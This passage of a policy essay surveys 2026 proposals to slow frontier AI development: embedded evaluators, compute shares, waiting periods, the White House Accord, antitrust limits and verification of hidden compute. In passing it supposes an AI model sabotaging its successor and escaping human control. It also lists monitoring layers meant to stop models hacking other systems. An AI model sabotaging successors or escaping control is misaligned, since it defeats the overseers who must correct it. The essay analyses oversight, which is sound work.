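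The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helps explain why so many senior people could sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that this modest request is worth making because, unless people lay the groundwork in advance, they will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to do it by much worse means. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like developers to start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government gets involved.

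Company leaders' views were changing too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, who had long advocated fast development, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

The government had already shown that it could hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, and a company can still use a model for research while its release is blocked.

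### Evaluators first, then a law

Amodei proposed three steps in September, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
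3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The evaluators come first because a limit on speed does little if nobody can check it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

He turned the plan into a draft for legislation in November, with five principles that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes them, the law would require:

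- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or enters internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both a release and training inside the company
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- thresholds beyond which a company can't train or deploy a more capable model unless its safety and security have improved to match

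This proposal is considerably stronger than Hassabis's because it covers what happens inside a company before release. The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

A lot would depend on how the law defined "significantly more capable". If the wait applied only to improvements of 10% or more on some measure, a company could make ten improvements of 5% each, for a total gain of 63%, without ever waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through a full waiting period.

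### Rationing chips, models or risk

The AI Futures Project worked out several rules in more detail in August. They are meant for the American government, which could impose them without waiting for other countries:

- **A temporary ban.** Companies stop improving frontier models. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Fixed shares of compute.** At least 70% goes to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capability research.
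- **An age limit.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a maximum.

The group recommends the ban only as a stopgap, followed by either the fixed shares or the age limit. It would move to the risk limit once there are assessors able to run it.

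Under the fixed shares, companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety research that counts towards their 25%. An auditor can't easily tell safety research from capability research, but a company has little reason to pass off capability research as safety work if its rivals get the results for free. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the company's production systems, because publishing them would reveal secrets. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5% and letting auditors approve exceptions.

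The age limit is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The public would usually get a new model months before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The rule would also be a good basis for compromise, because it would slow progress most if AI were rapidly improving itself, and someone who doubts that this will happen would expect it to slow progress only a little.

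The risk limit is the best of the four in principle, because a company could go faster if it found a safer way to work. If it caught a model trying to sabotage its successor, it would have a reason to withdraw the model instead of just developing the next one more slowly. But the group's illustrative limit is about 1% per company per month, so three companies at the limit for 18 months would together have a 42% chance (1 − 0.99^54) of causing a catastrophe. The group calls this risk enormously high and chose it as roughly what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. The limit also depends more on assessors' judgment than shares of compute do, so companies would press for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

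| Proposal | What starts a slowdown | Who decides | How outsiders check | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A model fails a danger test | Developers, a shared auditor or the law | Whistleblowers and auditors | Bad publicity, a lawsuit or a fine |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Rivals agree to stop too | Each developer | Undecided | The others are free to resume |
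| Hassabis, July | A serious enough danger | The standards body | Tests before release | It loses American customers, once tests are compulsory |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Undecided | Governments | With tools that don't exist yet | Undecided |
| AI Futures Project, August | AI is close to automating all coding | The American government | Auditors inside companies | Government penalties |
| Amodei, September | Progress exceeds an agreed rate | Companies, with governments' help | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report it |
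| Amodei, November | A much more capable model, or one whose safety lags | A government agency and licensed testers | Embedded evaluators and audits | Testers can block training or release |

Without a government to enforce an agreement to slow down, the only penalties for breaking it are bad publicity, a lawsuit and the loss of the others' cooperation. NIH could impose stronger penalties in 1976 because it was paying for the recombinant DNA research it regulated.

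### What rivals have agreed so far

The most formal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
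2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking the agreement, so a company could have all four layers in place and still train its next model as fast as possible. In Gan's model, the Accord therefore doesn't slow the race. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

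The Accord could still have prevented some of the mistakes that led to the Hugging Face attack. A committee of independent directors might have overruled the OpenAI executives who put the schedule ahead of employees' warnings, if those warnings had reached the committee.

Embedded evaluators have made more practical progress. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic produced the best outside estimate of how fast the company is improving its models, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators as he promised. But Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its compute midway, and it redacted much of METR's strongest evidence. Evaluators who are inside a company by invitation can't insist on seeing more. To enforce a limit on compute, they would need a legal power to do so, similar to the one bank supervisors have.

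Governments have only begun to talk. In September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit either side's progress. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. AI developers expect to automate their own research in much less time.

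### When slowing down together is illegal

American companies that agreed to pause together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors not to develop or sell products.

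Safety may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Even if the federal government chose not to sue, states and customers could.

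The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that stops on its own has little to fear because it makes no agreement. A formal pact between rivals is the riskiest arrangement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market. Felstead points out that the firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

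A president's approval would not necessarily protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along. The Accord largely avoids the problem because it doesn't limit what anyone produces.

The government could remove much of the legal uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. A law that required developers to stop at stated capability levels would be better still, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead rightly wants any exemption to be narrow, because a pause could also benefit companies commercially by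 letting them all cut their research budgets and keep selling last year's models at last year's prices.

### Finding hidden work

A lawful agreement can still fail if companies race in secret, since even a short delay in discovering a cheat can make it too risky for others to hold back. Under the AI Futures Project's fixed shares, an auditor would have to confirm that chips reserved for customers were serving customers. A company might have a friendly customer use its models to produce training data and send it back, or train new models on records of its customers' conversations; the group would ban both practices. Under a temporary ban, a company could prepare training data in advance and resume with a head start.

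A large company could benefit from hiding even a small share of its compute. Five percent of Colossus 2, the largest data center, is equivalent to about 57,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 70% of the compute at Huawei's Horinger site. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a company that was allowed 5% for capability research and secretly used another 5% would do that research about 41% faster.

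Hiding that much would be hard with auditors on site, because many employees would have to know and keep quiet. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by the government would be enough within the United States. If penalties were harsh, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be most of what is needed.

Checking another country is harder, since its government could help companies cheat or tamper with the equipment. The group wants devices such as taps on a data center's network, which could help inspectors confirm that the chips are running existing models rather than training new ones. Somebody would have to develop and install these devices before an agreement could rely on them. Inspectors would also need to find unmonitored chips outside the agreement, which the group calls dark compute.

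### Developers outside the deal

No Chinese company signed the Accord. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind in capability but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have less American work to copy. A slowdown by American companies alone could therefore give them about a year of extra time at most, and the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. An agreement that included China might give many years.

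The group also argues that a slower pace could leave the United States with a longer lead when it mattered, if companies used the time to make their models harder to steal. An American slowdown would therefore need to include security requirements as well as limits on the pace of development.

### Who benefits, and who decides

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit. Established companies have often done this, usually by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Anthropic could bear the cost of lawyers, audits and evaluators more easily than a company a tenth of its size.

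Some features of the plan don't fit the charge. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. If the legal waiting period worked like Anthropic's own, it would cover only models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leader more than the companies catching up. A company seeking protection would probably also want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, but Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing both.

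The reactions of other companies are harder to interpret. Altman and Musk would probably not have welcomed a plan that helped only Anthropic, but all the leaders might gain from rules that kept newcomers out. Parekh notes that Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the September plan, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so Huang has his own reason to oppose a slowdown.

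The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep companies from choosing their own inspectors or writing the thresholds, but it doesn't support self-regulation, which gives companies even more control over the rules. Yet Sacks praised the Accord, in which companies police themselves, as proof that they were "accepting responsibility".

Karpf asks who should pace the frontier, and is wary of a call for restraint that comes from the company in the lead. Better rules wouldn't fully answer him if the companies still set the pace. Biologists faced the same complaint over Asilomar, where researchers largely judged the safety of their own field and set aside questions such as biological weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that they had made public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local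 residents to review it. After months of study, the residents recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed.

Few people now defend letting a single company set the pace of AI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should set it, with help from new institutions that can evaluate frontier models. But those institutions would depend on the companies to volunteer much of their information until evaluators had a legal right to it. Elected governments can also use their power badly, so the AI Futures Project prefers simple limits on compute until there are assessors people can trust.

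### Is pacing too weak?

Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to braking. He says pacing is more like not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. Häggström objects that 65 is already too fast near a cliff.

To support this, Häggström calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and each one brings a 14-day wait, people gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants by law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for. But this assumes that research stops completely during each wait, so the total is much longer than Gould and Bostock's 126 days. Häggström is therefore right that the waiting period alone is too weak. The last of Amodei's five principles could do much more, because it would hold up a new model until safety had caught up, however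 long that took. Its effect would depend on where the government set the thresholds.

Häggström also rejects waiting for others. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that, and he sides with people who want developers to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, and Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have answered him. A company that stopped alone could still campaign for a law that also bound its rivals. It would have less commercial influence, but nobody could accuse it of asking for rules to protect its lead.

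A mild rule now would be more useful if it prepared governments to enforce a strict one later. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but they all want to start practicing. They suggest beginning with a requirement to spend 5% to 20% of compute on safety research and publish the results. Auditors could then learn how to count chips and handle disputes while mistakes would still do little harm.
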